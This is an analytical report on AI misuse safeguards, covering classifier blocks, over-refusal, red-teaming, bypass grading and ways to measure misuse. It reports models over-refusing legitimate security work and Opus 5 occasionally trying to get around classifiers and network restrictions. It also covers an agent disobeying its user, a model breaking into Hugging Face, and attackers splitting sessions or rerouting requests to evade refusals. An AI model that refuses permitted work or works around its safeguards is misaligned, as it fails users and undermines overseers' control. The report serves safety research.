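Fable 5 scored 33.7% on this test and Opus 5 scored 44.4%, although Anthropic considers Fable 5 the more capable model overall. Opus 4.8, which took over when a classifier flagged an attempt, scored 18.7% by itself. If the interrupted attempts were of typical difficulty and succeeded at the same rate as Opus 4.8 alone, Fable 5 would have scored about 39% without interruptions. On that rough estimate, the classifiers account for about half of the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5.

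OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no classifiers on the same tasks. This doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards are better, because a classifier that misses a lot of misuse would give the same result. To compare the two companies fairly, someone would also have to test both systems on matched harmful tasks.

According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's classifiers triggered more often than those of Opus 5. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which matters as much as the reduction in blocks because any developer can reduce blocks by making a classifier more lenient.

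### Defenders' complaints and the developers' answer

Security researchers began complaining within days of Fable 5's launch. Сизов (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force, who said the model rejected anything even indirectly related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another experienced researcher, said users were moved to the weaker model just for asking for secure code. He thought the system was reacting to keywords. Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so such a block is an error by the company's own definition.

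By August the complaint had become a broader argument. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for the threat-research group Cisco Talos, is named for the time defenders lose when safeguards get in their way. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the work by hand, possibly during an attack, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them. Bianco thinks the lost time was acceptable when hosted models were far ahead of open-weight ones, but that the gap in reasoning has mostly closed.

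Bianco offers little evidence of how often this happens, apart from Hugging Face's experience in July. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse, and to have another model ready for when one does. Tracking refusals would help to provide the missing evidence, and a team that did it could give a developer examples of blocked work that no laboratory test would have included.

Anthropic responds that it knew the blocks would be frustrating and accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), defends the company similarly, arguing that in some cases the practical alternative was only the weaker model. This is a good answer for a programmer who occasionally loses Fable 5 for an hour, but it means much less to someone who responds to break-ins for a living, because the abilities Anthropic released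 are mostly not the ones that person needs.

### Why an average can hide the cost

Suppose a model handles a million sessions, 5,000 of them from security staff. Its classifiers interrupt 30% of the security sessions and 0.05% of the rest. That makes about 1,500 interrupted security sessions and 500 others, or 0.2% of all sessions. The developer could truthfully report that 99.8% of sessions run without interruption, even though security staff are interrupted in almost a third of theirs.

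Independent tests of Fable 5 show the same pattern. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that fallback affected roughly 8% of the tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. But when another company, Vals AI, asked questions about biology and cybersecurity, nearly all were refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

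The article's figures for Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, show a smaller drop, but they also show how an overall score can hide it. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The combined score was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted. Diversion therefore left the overall score less than a percentage point below the rate for tasks Fable 5 completed itself, even though the pass rate on diverted tasks was more than five points lower. Some of that five-point difference may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

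Real traffic is a better guide than invented prompts to which legitimate users a measure hinders. When Anthropic replayed purely defensive sessions from earlier models, Opus 5's classifiers blocked far fewer than Fable 5's did, and they caught nearly as large a share of harmful examples. It is right to publish these two measurements together. But existing traffic leaves out people who have already stopped using the model for security work, so it probably understates the effect on legitimate users.

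The pass mark should apply to each affected group separately. A developer might decide in advance that classifiers may interrupt no more than 1% of sessions in each group, such as incident responders, malware analysts and people who maintain open-source software. If one group is far over the limit, the system has failed, whatever the overall average. The developer may still release it, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, but it should tell that group plainly that the model isn't ready for them.

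### Whether the safeguard holds under attack

Red-teaming means asking skilled people or other AI models to get past a safeguard before criminals do. The result depends on what the testers were allowed to do, and almost any system will look strong if they get only one try at each request and no feedback.

Anthropic's automated attacker, described earlier, has much more freedom. It can make up to 400 calls to the protected model and can return to an earlier point after a block. The tasks imitate ransomware, data theft and other attacks inside a sealed test environment. A program then checks whether the attack worked. This check matters because an answer can look alarming but be useless to an attacker, and a grader who only reads the answer may not be able to tell.

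Three outside companies also tested Opus 5's safeguards on a set of example tasks. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using an approach that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker 150 times on each task, also without success.

These results are good, but they don't rule out success by a determined attacker. If each automated attempt had a 2% chance of success, all 150 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰). So the Gray Swan result makes a success rate much above 2% unlikely for that attacker, but it provides little evidence about lower rates or better methods. The human testers spent about 116 hours in total, while people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's 2025 classifier prototype, and a popular model will face far more effort than that in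 its first week.

Companies can continue testing after release by offering bounties, which pay or credit outsiders who report ways past the safeguards. Anthropic takes reports on Fable 5 through HackerOne, which security researchers already use to report software flaws. It also said in June that it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Bounties reach people a company would not think to hire, but someone who finds a serious weakness may be able to sell it for more elsewhere.

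Government testers can offer a more independent view. Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But Amazon researchers had got past the earlier version, so a favourable verdict doesn't mean that nobody will find a gap.

The UK AI Security Institute published guidance on evaluating misuse safeguards in 2025. It recommends that developers first write down what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. Developers then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, and plan how to reassess them after release. Finally, they explain whether the evidence and the plan together justify going ahead. The order matters because a company that sets its requirements after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones it has already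 met.

For a downloadable model, testers also have to fine-tune copies on ordinary text and on text about the restricted subject, and record how much training it takes to restore the capability. The tests of data filtering, GRAM and REX described earlier ranged from about half a million tokens to 305 million, so a claim that a model "resists retraining" means little without the amount. Testers should compare that amount with the training needed to teach the same subject to a model that never learned it. If restoring the capability takes much less, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. The developer should be stricter with a downloadable model than with a hosted one, because it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

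Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to attack, so the test has to be whether getting around the measure takes more effort or money than the expected attackers are likely to spend. A hosted system clearly fails if someone finds a method that takes little effort or money, works on many harmful tasks, and provides help that isn't available elsewhere.

### Grading a bypass

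When testers find a bypass, the developer has to decide how urgently to respond. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating bypasses in cybersecurity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Testers score a bypass on four axes and add up the scores.

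| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high or low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | High if it greatly speeds up an expert's work; low if an expert must sort good output from bad |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack the same method works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models an attack takes, once the method is known | High if it works on the first or second try |
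| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the method | High if it is already public; zero if finding it takes months of specialist work |

If a bypass provides no capability gain, scoring stops and the result is level 0. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, described earlier, a bypass that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same bypass would be scored level 0 today.

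A reviewer therefore can't grade a bypass just by reading the conversation. Someone has to try the same task with other models and ordinary security tools, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. The rating needs a date, as does the definition of the misuse pattern.

Because the scores are added together, a method that gives experts a great deal of help but is hard to find could get the same total as a well-known trick that gives only a little. Anthropic partly deals with this by treating the total as a minimum. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if a narrow method has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. The most dangerous cases therefore depend on judgement, and the case for outside reviewers is strongest there because the company whose product is at fault may otherwise be the one judging.

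The scale would need changes before anyone used it for biology. In computer security, a method that works on many targets usually does more damage than one that works once. With a dangerous pathogen, a single answer that supplies a missing step could be enough to enable serious harm, so a low score for breadth would be falsely reassuring.

Anthropic reported in September that it had found no critical bypass of Fable 5.1, and it had said the same of Fable 5 and Opus 5. This doesn't show how many less severe bypasses testers found.

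### Effects on requests outside the misuse pattern

Training a model to refuse one thing can make it refuse others. Ordinary over-refusal tests detect this only when the request is plainly harmless. Pattison and colleagues instead studied requests to break rules that arguably don't deserve to be followed, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families or a workplace rule that an employer changed retroactively.

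The researchers had a language model write 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. Some involved a fair rule and served as a control. In the rest, the authority had no right to impose the rule, the rule itself was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. They combined these situations with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. Automatic checks removed cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, or where the method of breaking it gave a separate reason to refuse. Two people then reviewed 200 of the final cases and approved 98%.

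Eighteen model versions from seven families answered the requests, and another model judged whether each answer gave advice the user could act on. The models gave such advice in only 24.6% of 19,430 answers about rules that did not deserve to be followed, and in 4.2% of answers about fair rules. The fairness of the rule therefore had some effect on their answers.

The models declined 59.6% of requests even after the researchers excluded the many that involved knowledge that could be dangerous in other hands. That danger therefore doesn't seem to explain all the refusals.

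Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with between 7.7% and 10.8% of requests to break rules that didn't deserve to be followed. Grok 4 helped with 58% of them, but it also helped people break fair rules 33.5% of the time. Making a model more permissive would therefore reduce unwarranted refusals but increase help with breaking fair rules, much as lowering a classifier's sensitivity reduces false alarms but lets more misuse through.

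In more than half of the refusals, the model first discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models can often reason about a rule's legitimacy without acting on that reasoning. The true share is probably lower, because human reviewers found that the judging model counted too many answers as including such a discussion.

The headline figure also needs careful reading, because "refusal" here includes answers that offer alternatives. If a tenant asks how to get around an unfair rule and the model explains how to challenge it legally, that answer counts as a failure to help, though many people would call it good advice. The researchers also didn't compare the same model before and after safety training, so they can't say how much of the behaviour came from training against misuse.

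A developer can fill that gap by comparing versions of its own model trained with and without the new safeguard. Its tests could include requests of this kind, such as one from an employee whose company has forbidden them to report a security flaw. The safeguard passes if the two versions respond in much the same way. If the version with the safeguard starts refusing to help whistle-blowers and tenants, the training has taught it a much broader rule than "don't write exploits".

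### Whether strong safeguards can cause misalignment

In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, Siméon Campos, writing as simeon_c (2026), argues that strong training against misuse can make a model act against its own user. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people responsible for it want.

His argument starts from how well current models resist manipulation. He says no human could withstand such persistent and sophisticated attempts to extract forbidden help. He thinks training a model to this level must leave deep effects, which he compares to trauma. The model would treat ordinary requests near the forbidden subject as threats and might take drastic steps to avoid helping. It might also develop the general drives that some theorists expect of goal-directed systems, such as protecting itself or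 gaining power.

The post followed an incident in November in which his co-founder got, in effect, the reply "Sorry Davidad, I'm afraid I can't do that". The phrase echoes a line from the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which refuses its crew's orders. simeon_c attributes the behaviour directly to safeguards against misuse.

One incident of an agent disobeying instructions can't establish that the model's safeguards caused it. An agent might disobey because its instructions conflict, because the task resembles an attack, or because the software coordinating several agents has a fault. Finding the cause would require repeating the task many times with versions of the model that differ only in their safeguards.

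simeon_c also points out that recent incidents have clustered around cybersecurity and its testing. Anthropic noticed some of the same events. When it released Fable 5.1, it said that incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain about the risk of misalignment. But these evaluations ask models to break into things, so one would expect more trouble there even if safeguards had no side effects. The best-known case is also awkward for his argument. Bianco writes that OpenAI had deliberately removed the model's guardrails for the test in which it broke into Hugging Face. Earlier safety training could still have left some effect, but active safeguards were clearly not needed for the model to behave badly.

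Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 give some further evidence against a general trade-off. Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison and had the best overall results in an automated audit of its behaviour. If resistance to misuse usually caused misalignment, one would expect the opposite. This evidence is weak, though, because the models differ in many other ways and a broad audit could miss a problem that appears only on subjects close to a forbidden one.

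There are small signs that models sometimes work against their safeguards. While monitoring its own staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic saw the model occasionally try to get around classifiers or network restrictions. These attempts and some rarer incidents made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task, which fits an agent working around an obstacle better than one that has become hostile to its user.

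How a developer trains a model may matter more than how firmly the model refuses. In the Anthropic experiments described earlier, teaching Claude the reasons for good behaviour made misconduct rarer. Those experiments didn't involve resistance to misuse, so they don't answer simeon_c's point, but they show that safety training can generalise in helpful ways as well as harmful ones.

simeon_c proposes three investigations. In the first, researchers would write prompts that range from closely related to cybersecurity to obviously unrelated, and measure misaligned behaviour at each distance. He predicts a steep rise near the subject. Outside researchers could do this now. To support his explanation, though, they would also need a version of the model without the misuse training, because security tasks may produce more bad behaviour for other reasons.

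In the second, OpenAI and Anthropic would use their private records to estimate how many recent serious cyberattacks involved their models. He suggests that either company could double its own figure to get a rough total. If models from the leading companies played a part in more than half of the attacks, he would remove the cybersecurity safeguards trained into the models. This threshold is hard to justify because it counts the attacks that got through and ignores those that the safeguards stopped, and the number of successful attacks could rise sharply if the safeguards were removed.

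The third experiment is the most informative. Researchers would vary the safeguards inside the model and the strictness of the filters around it, and test every combination. simeon_c weakly suspects that filters alone might cause some of the problem, since a filter can end an agent's run. Fallback to another model would make a good extra condition because it lets the work continue. Developers already have much of what they need for this experiment, such as Anthropic's helpful-only models and its Mythos and Fable pairs.

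No such controlled comparison appears to have been published. Even so, simeon_c favours removing most cybersecurity safeguards, including the filters, alongside a large effort to help defenders adopt AI. For biology, he would keep the classifiers and remove only the safeguards trained into the model. He accepts that the cybersecurity change would give unskilled attackers more help, and says the decision needs experimental evidence.

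The evidence so far doesn't support removing the trained safeguards, and without them anyone who got past the classifier would face a model that hasn't been trained to refuse. A developer can test for the side effect before release with modest effort and, if it appears, can try gentler training or rely more on classifiers for that subject.

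## Measuring whether misuse falls

A safeguard can pass every test before release and still not reduce misuse. To find out whether misuse falls, the developer has to decide what to count, estimate it accurately, and work out what would have happened without the safeguard. Very little published evidence covers the last step.

### Four quantities

People who say misuse has fallen may mean any of four quantities. The first is attempts, the sessions in which someone tries to use the model for the harmful purpose. The second is assisted attempts, in which the model gives help that matters. The third is the harm people do with the model's help, and the fourth is all harm of the same kind, whatever tools people used.

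The four can move in different directions. Here is an invented example of a company that introduces a safeguard against exploit-writing:

| Quantity | Year before | Year after | Change | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% | The company, from its records |
| Assisted attempts | 300 | 60 | −80% | The company, if someone judges the answers |
| Break-ins that used the model's help | 20 | 5 | −75% | Nobody reliably, though investigators can trace some |
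| Break-ins by any means | 5,000 | 4,997 | −0.06% | Victims, insurers and police, incompletely |

Attempts rise because people rephrase their requests after a refusal. Attackers carry out 15 fewer break-ins with this model's help, but they use another model to carry out 12 of those, so the total falls by only 3. The company could truthfully announce an 80% reduction even though the number of break-ins had hardly changed. The number of assisted attempts is the best measure of whether the safeguard works, while total harm shows whether the public is safer.

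Even a company that hosts its own model can't observe all attempts at misuse. Some business customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of their data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had disrupted, describes a platform for virologists that used a no-retention service to hide its requests.

Harm is even harder to observe, because someone has to connect a conversation with a victim. Investigators can sometimes do this when an attacker uses the model as an agent on the victim's systems. In one such case, Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, had taken more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. If someone instead copies an exploit out of a chat and uses it elsewhere, the company running the model may never find out. The developer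 of a downloadable model normally can't observe any of the four quantities.

### Estimating prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all use that is misuse of a given kind. The most direct way to estimate it is to draw sessions at random, have people read them, and count the harmful ones. But misuse is rare, so this takes a lot of reading.

Suppose a safeguard halves the share of sessions involving misuse, from 0.10% to 0.05%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate, reviewers would have to correctly classify about 47,000 sessions from before the safeguard and another 47,000 from after it. They could expect to find about 47 cases of misuse in the first sample and 24 in the second. At five minutes a session, each sample would take about 3,900 hours to review. Detecting a halving of misuse that is a hundred times rarer, as serious planning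 of a biological weapon might be, would require about 4.7 million sessions per sample.

An automatic detector can read far more, but its errors distort the count. Sensitivity is the share of harmful sessions that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate combines true and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

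Solving for the true rate gives a correction that dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it when a language model does the grading:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, a flagged rate of 1.094% gives (0.01094 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.10%. The trouble starts when the true rate changes:

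| True rate of misuse | Specificity | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | 99% | 1.094% |
| 0.05% | 99% | 1.047% |
| 0.05% | 98.9% | about 1.15% |

Misuse has halved, but the flagged rate falls by only about 4% because nearly all the flags are false alarms. If specificity also drops from 99% to 98.9%, as it could when a new term of computer security courses begins, the flagged rate rises. A developer who still assumed a specificity of 99% would then calculate a true misuse rate of 0.16% and conclude that misuse had risen by more than half.

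The developer can estimate the detector's error rates by running it on sessions that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both these estimates and the flagged rate. When misuse is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. With 10,000 labelled harmless sessions, the developer would know specificity only to within about 0.2 percentage points, which is twice the prevalence it is trying to measure. Narrowing that to 0.02 points would take nearly a million labelled sessions, far more than the 47,000 randomly chosen sessions that reviewers would need to read.

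A developer can estimate the change alone with less human review. If specificity is the same in both periods, it cancels out when the developer subtracts one flagged rate from the other. Dividing the difference of 0.047 points by 0.94 gives the correct fall of 0.05 points. The detector would have to process about 750,000 sessions per period, which is feasible because no person has to read them. But this works only if specificity stays the same, and a drop in specificity of less than 0.05 points would completely hide the halving of misuse.

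A new model could easily cause such a slip by writing in a different style. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of measured error rates for several models assumes the detector has the same error rates on all of them. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

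The formula can produce a negative prevalence if the flagged rate is lower than the expected rate of false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments, set such results to zero. For misuse, a zero obtained this way would mean only that the detector's errors were too large to measure whatever misuse there was. Nor does a low flagged rate show that misuse is rare if the detector misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about automatic graders of transaction agents, one of which caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault it was looking for.

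Using a detector and human reviewers together can work better than using either alone. The detector flags generously, and people check everything it flags plus a random sample of what it cleared. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, used most of this method to study a different kind of misuse, in which users asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. They collected public conversations in February and March 2026 and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An open-weight model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations analysed. Excluding requests from users who said they were the person in the picture reduced this to 2.94%.

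Checking flagged conversations removes false alarms but doesn't find the real requests that the model missed. To look for those, Fontana and colleagues had three people label 100 flagged and 100 cleared conversations. The model had found more than 98% of the real requests in this sample, so the researchers concluded that it had probably missed few overall. But its score implies that it missed at least one among the 100 cleared conversations, and there were 18 times as many cleared conversations as flagged ones. If 1% of all cleared conversations contained a real request, there would be about 470 more, and prevalence would be about 4%. Developers should therefore have people check many more than 100 of the conversations their detector clears.

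It also matters whether a study counts cases or users. In the Grok study, 170 repeat requesters made up a fifth of the users with confirmed cases but accounted for 56% of the cases, and the nine most active users accounted for 20%. Banning those nine could therefore have cut the number of cases by a fifth while leaving almost as many people misusing the model. The figure of 47,000 sessions is also a minimum, because the calculation treats sessions as independent, and a few busy users can shift the result.

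### Studying traffic without reading it

Reviewing random sessions means reading the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for avoiding this. A language model summarises each conversation while leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries into clusters. The model then names and describes each cluster, and analysts see only those descriptions. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

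Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation would have revealed the network. Clio also showed where existing classifiers flagged too much or too little. But to protect privacy, it discards any cluster that comes from only a few accounts, so it could easily miss one person planning a serious attack. The published analysis also left out business customers. Clio is better at finding large, unexpected patterns than at measuring how often rare ones occur.

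*Who's in Charge?* (2026) later used the same framework to measure patterns that researchers had defined in advance. It examined about 1.5 million interactions with Claude from one week in December 2025. An automatic screen selected 7.35% of them for closer classification, and nobody read the raw conversations. The study looked for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, which is a different problem from misuse. But a company could use the same method to count exploit requests in the weeks before and after it introduced a safeguard, provided that it also measured the classifiers' errors.

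### Before and after

The clearest published example of measuring a rare problem before and after a change concerns vulnerable users rather than malicious ones. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also measured how often its models responded badly to such mental health problems before and after an October 2025 update.

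| How OpenAI measured the change | Earlier model | Fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Recent real traffic | GPT-5 as released on 15 August | 65% |
| Clinicians judging answers in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% |
| Automatic grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 89% |

The last figure follows from a rise in acceptable responses from 27% to 92%. The three results don't contradict each other, because the conversations and the earlier models differ. But a company that published only one of them could have reported an improvement as small as 39% or as large as 89%. OpenAI also reported that its clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable because its methods would change. Developers that measure misuse should likewise publish several measures and describe their weaknesses.

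These figures are good evidence that OpenAI's changes improved the responses, since the company directly controls how its model answers. They don't show which change was responsible, because OpenAI had also started sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. They also don't show whether users came to less harm. Improving responses to people in distress is also easier than reducing misuse, because these users are rarely trying to defeat the safeguard.

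Comparing misuse before and after a safeguard is introduced can mislead, because other changes made at the same time may also affect the result. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and measured how often the models themselves misbehaved. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single version was in use than from one version to the next. The researchers note that OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. If misuse fluctuates as much, the month before a safeguard and the month after could easily differ for reasons unrelated to the safeguard.

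A developer can reduce this risk by plotting many weeks on each side of the change and running the same detector over all of them. This requires stored data, so a company with a 30-day storage limit like Anthropic's would have to label a sample before the data is deleted. Otherwise the design raises few ethical problems, because nobody goes without the safeguard for the sake of the study.

No 2026 study appears to have measured deliberate misuse of a text-writing model before and after a safeguard. The closest example again concerns Grok's images. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of a sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. xAI, which makes Grok, had limited image-making on X to paying users on 9 January, according to Bloomberg's *XAI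 Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

A fall that steep in two weeks suggests that something xAI did had an effect, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date, according to data that The New York Times (2026) obtained from an analytics company. The first sample therefore included the beginning of a craze, which might have faded without any safeguard. The payment rule also changed who could make requests, so the later images came from a different group of users. In addition, a smaller share can still mean more images, since a tenth of 4.4 million is 440,000, almost three times as many as half of 312,000.

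X announced further technical restrictions on 14 January, too late to explain most of the fall that AI Forensics measured. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that people continued to make explicit images with Grok afterwards. Comparing AI Forensics' results with the Grok study from February and March can't show how much the restrictions achieved, because AI Forensics counted images of people wearing little clothing, while the Grok study counted requests to sexualise a real person.

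### Designs with a comparison group

In a staggered rollout, the developer introduces the safeguard to some accounts earlier than others, preferably in random order. Comparing the two groups during the same weeks removes the effect of anything that influences both, such as a news story or a holiday. The main source of error is attackers moving between the groups. Suppose each group contains 100 attackers, and the safeguard drives 50 attackers in the early group to open accounts in the late group. The early group now has 50 attackers and the late group has 150, so the safeguard appears to have cut misuse by two-thirds even though the total hasn't changed.

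The second group goes without a safeguard that the developer already has, which raises an ethical problem. This is easier to justify if the developer would have needed several weeks to introduce the safeguard everywhere anyway. Delaying a safeguard against biological weapons would be hard to justify.

A developer can also randomise the threshold at which a classifier blocks requests, giving some accounts a slightly stricter setting than others. With enough accounts, the two groups should differ only by chance, so this design gives the strongest evidence of what the stricter setting does, including how much more over-refusal it causes. Reviewers have to judge the results without the classifier's own flags, because a stricter threshold will produce more flags even if misuse is the same. Attackers with several accounts could still spoil the experiment by finding out which are less restricted.

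The developer should test only thresholds that it would be willing to use for everyone. For Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, this might mean varying the width of the safety margin while still blocking ransomware for all users. This experiment can't measure the effect of removing the classifier altogether, but that limitation is acceptable because measuring it would mean helping criminals.

The last comparison is with misuse that the new safeguard doesn't cover. Suppose exploit-writing falls from 0.10% to 0.06% of sessions, while requests for phishing emails, which the company handles as before, fall from 0.20% to 0.18%. If exploit-writing would also have fallen by a tenth without the safeguard, to 0.09%, then the safeguard accounts for a reduction of a third rather than 40%. This comparison corrects for changes that affect both kinds of misuse, such as an influx of harmless users who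 make all misuse a smaller share of traffic.

The comparison fails if the two kinds of misuse would have followed different trends anyway, or if attackers who can't get exploits turn to phishing instead. That would raise the phishing rate and exaggerate the benefit. Nobody loses protection because of the study, as long as the company doesn't leave phishing unguarded just to preserve the comparison.

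No developer appears to have used any of these three designs in a published test of a misuse safeguard. Williams and colleagues used a different method, which any company with stored conversations could adapt. They took real conversations up to a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. Every model received the same requests, so differences in the answers couldn't come from a change in who was asking. Running this method with a safeguard on and then off would give a good estimate of the safeguard's immediate effect on assisted attempts.

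The method can't show how users would react to a refusal, since their messages come from conversations with the old model. Its predictions also differed from the rates later seen in real use by a factor of 1.75 on average across the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked. That error is almost as large as the effect of a safeguard that halves misuse. In the worst case for GPT-5.4, misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which developers may be able to fix.

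### Displacement and adaptation

Displacement happens when people respond to a safeguard by getting the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's September report contains some of the best evidence that it occurs. In May 2026 the company's classifier blocked help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus. Such research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

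After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days and later arranged for biology requests to go to more permissive models. The virus research continued, even though Anthropic's own records of that work would have shown a safeguard that blocked every request for help with the application. Anthropic doesn't allege that the scientists intended harm.

Users switching to another model doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of a safeguard, because the substitute may be worse. Suppose a safeguard stops 100 users from getting working help with misuse, 80 of them switch to another model, and that model is half as likely to give them working help. Then 40 get help elsewhere, so 60 fewer users get help overall. In one case in the report, classifiers limited a researcher who was planning experiments on bird flu in mammals to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which the company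 estimated gave mostly clerical help.

Displacement can also make comparisons between products misleading. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* observes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have stronger safeguards than Grok, were far less visibly abused for sexualised images. It suggests that even basic safeguards can be effective. They may well be, but the same pattern would appear if abusers chose the least guarded tool. In that case, giving Grok the same safeguards might move the abuse to another, less guarded product.

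Misuse can also move between versions of one product. Bloomberg reported that when xAI began charging for image-making on X, people could still make images in the separate Grok app without a subscription. AI Forensics found that the app and the Grok website could produce much more explicit images than X allowed. Measuring only the images on X would overstate what the restrictions achieved. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), a broader study, looked at three forums where people make such images. Fontana and colleagues summarise it as finding that a new US regulation did not suppress activity on the forums.

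Other users stay with the same model and adapt their requests. One Iranian operator in Anthropic's report made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller sessions. The 90% refusal rate on obvious requests would therefore overstate the protection, since a persistent user soon stops making them. Misuse may fall at first and then rise again, so the developer should keep measuring for months.

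### Why recorded misuse can rise

A company that gets better at finding misuse can record more of it even as misuse falls. If misuse drops from 1,000 sessions to 700 while the share the detector catches rises from 50% to 90%, recorded cases rise from 500 to 630. To separate the two effects, the company can run the old detector alongside the new one for a while, or run the new one on a saved sample of old traffic.

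Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, show how hard such figures are to interpret. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk out of 100, based on the person behind the account, how much the model could contribute to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second.

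The researchers take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also found more people asking for help inside networks they had already entered, which supports their reading. But the percentage could rise even while misuse fell. Suppose 33 of 100 malicious accounts are at medium risk or above. If a safeguard drives away 41 of the 67 low-risk accounts and no others, those 33 become 56% of the remaining 59. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts that they knew enough about to classify, so these may not represent all banned accounts, let alone the ones that Anthropic never found.

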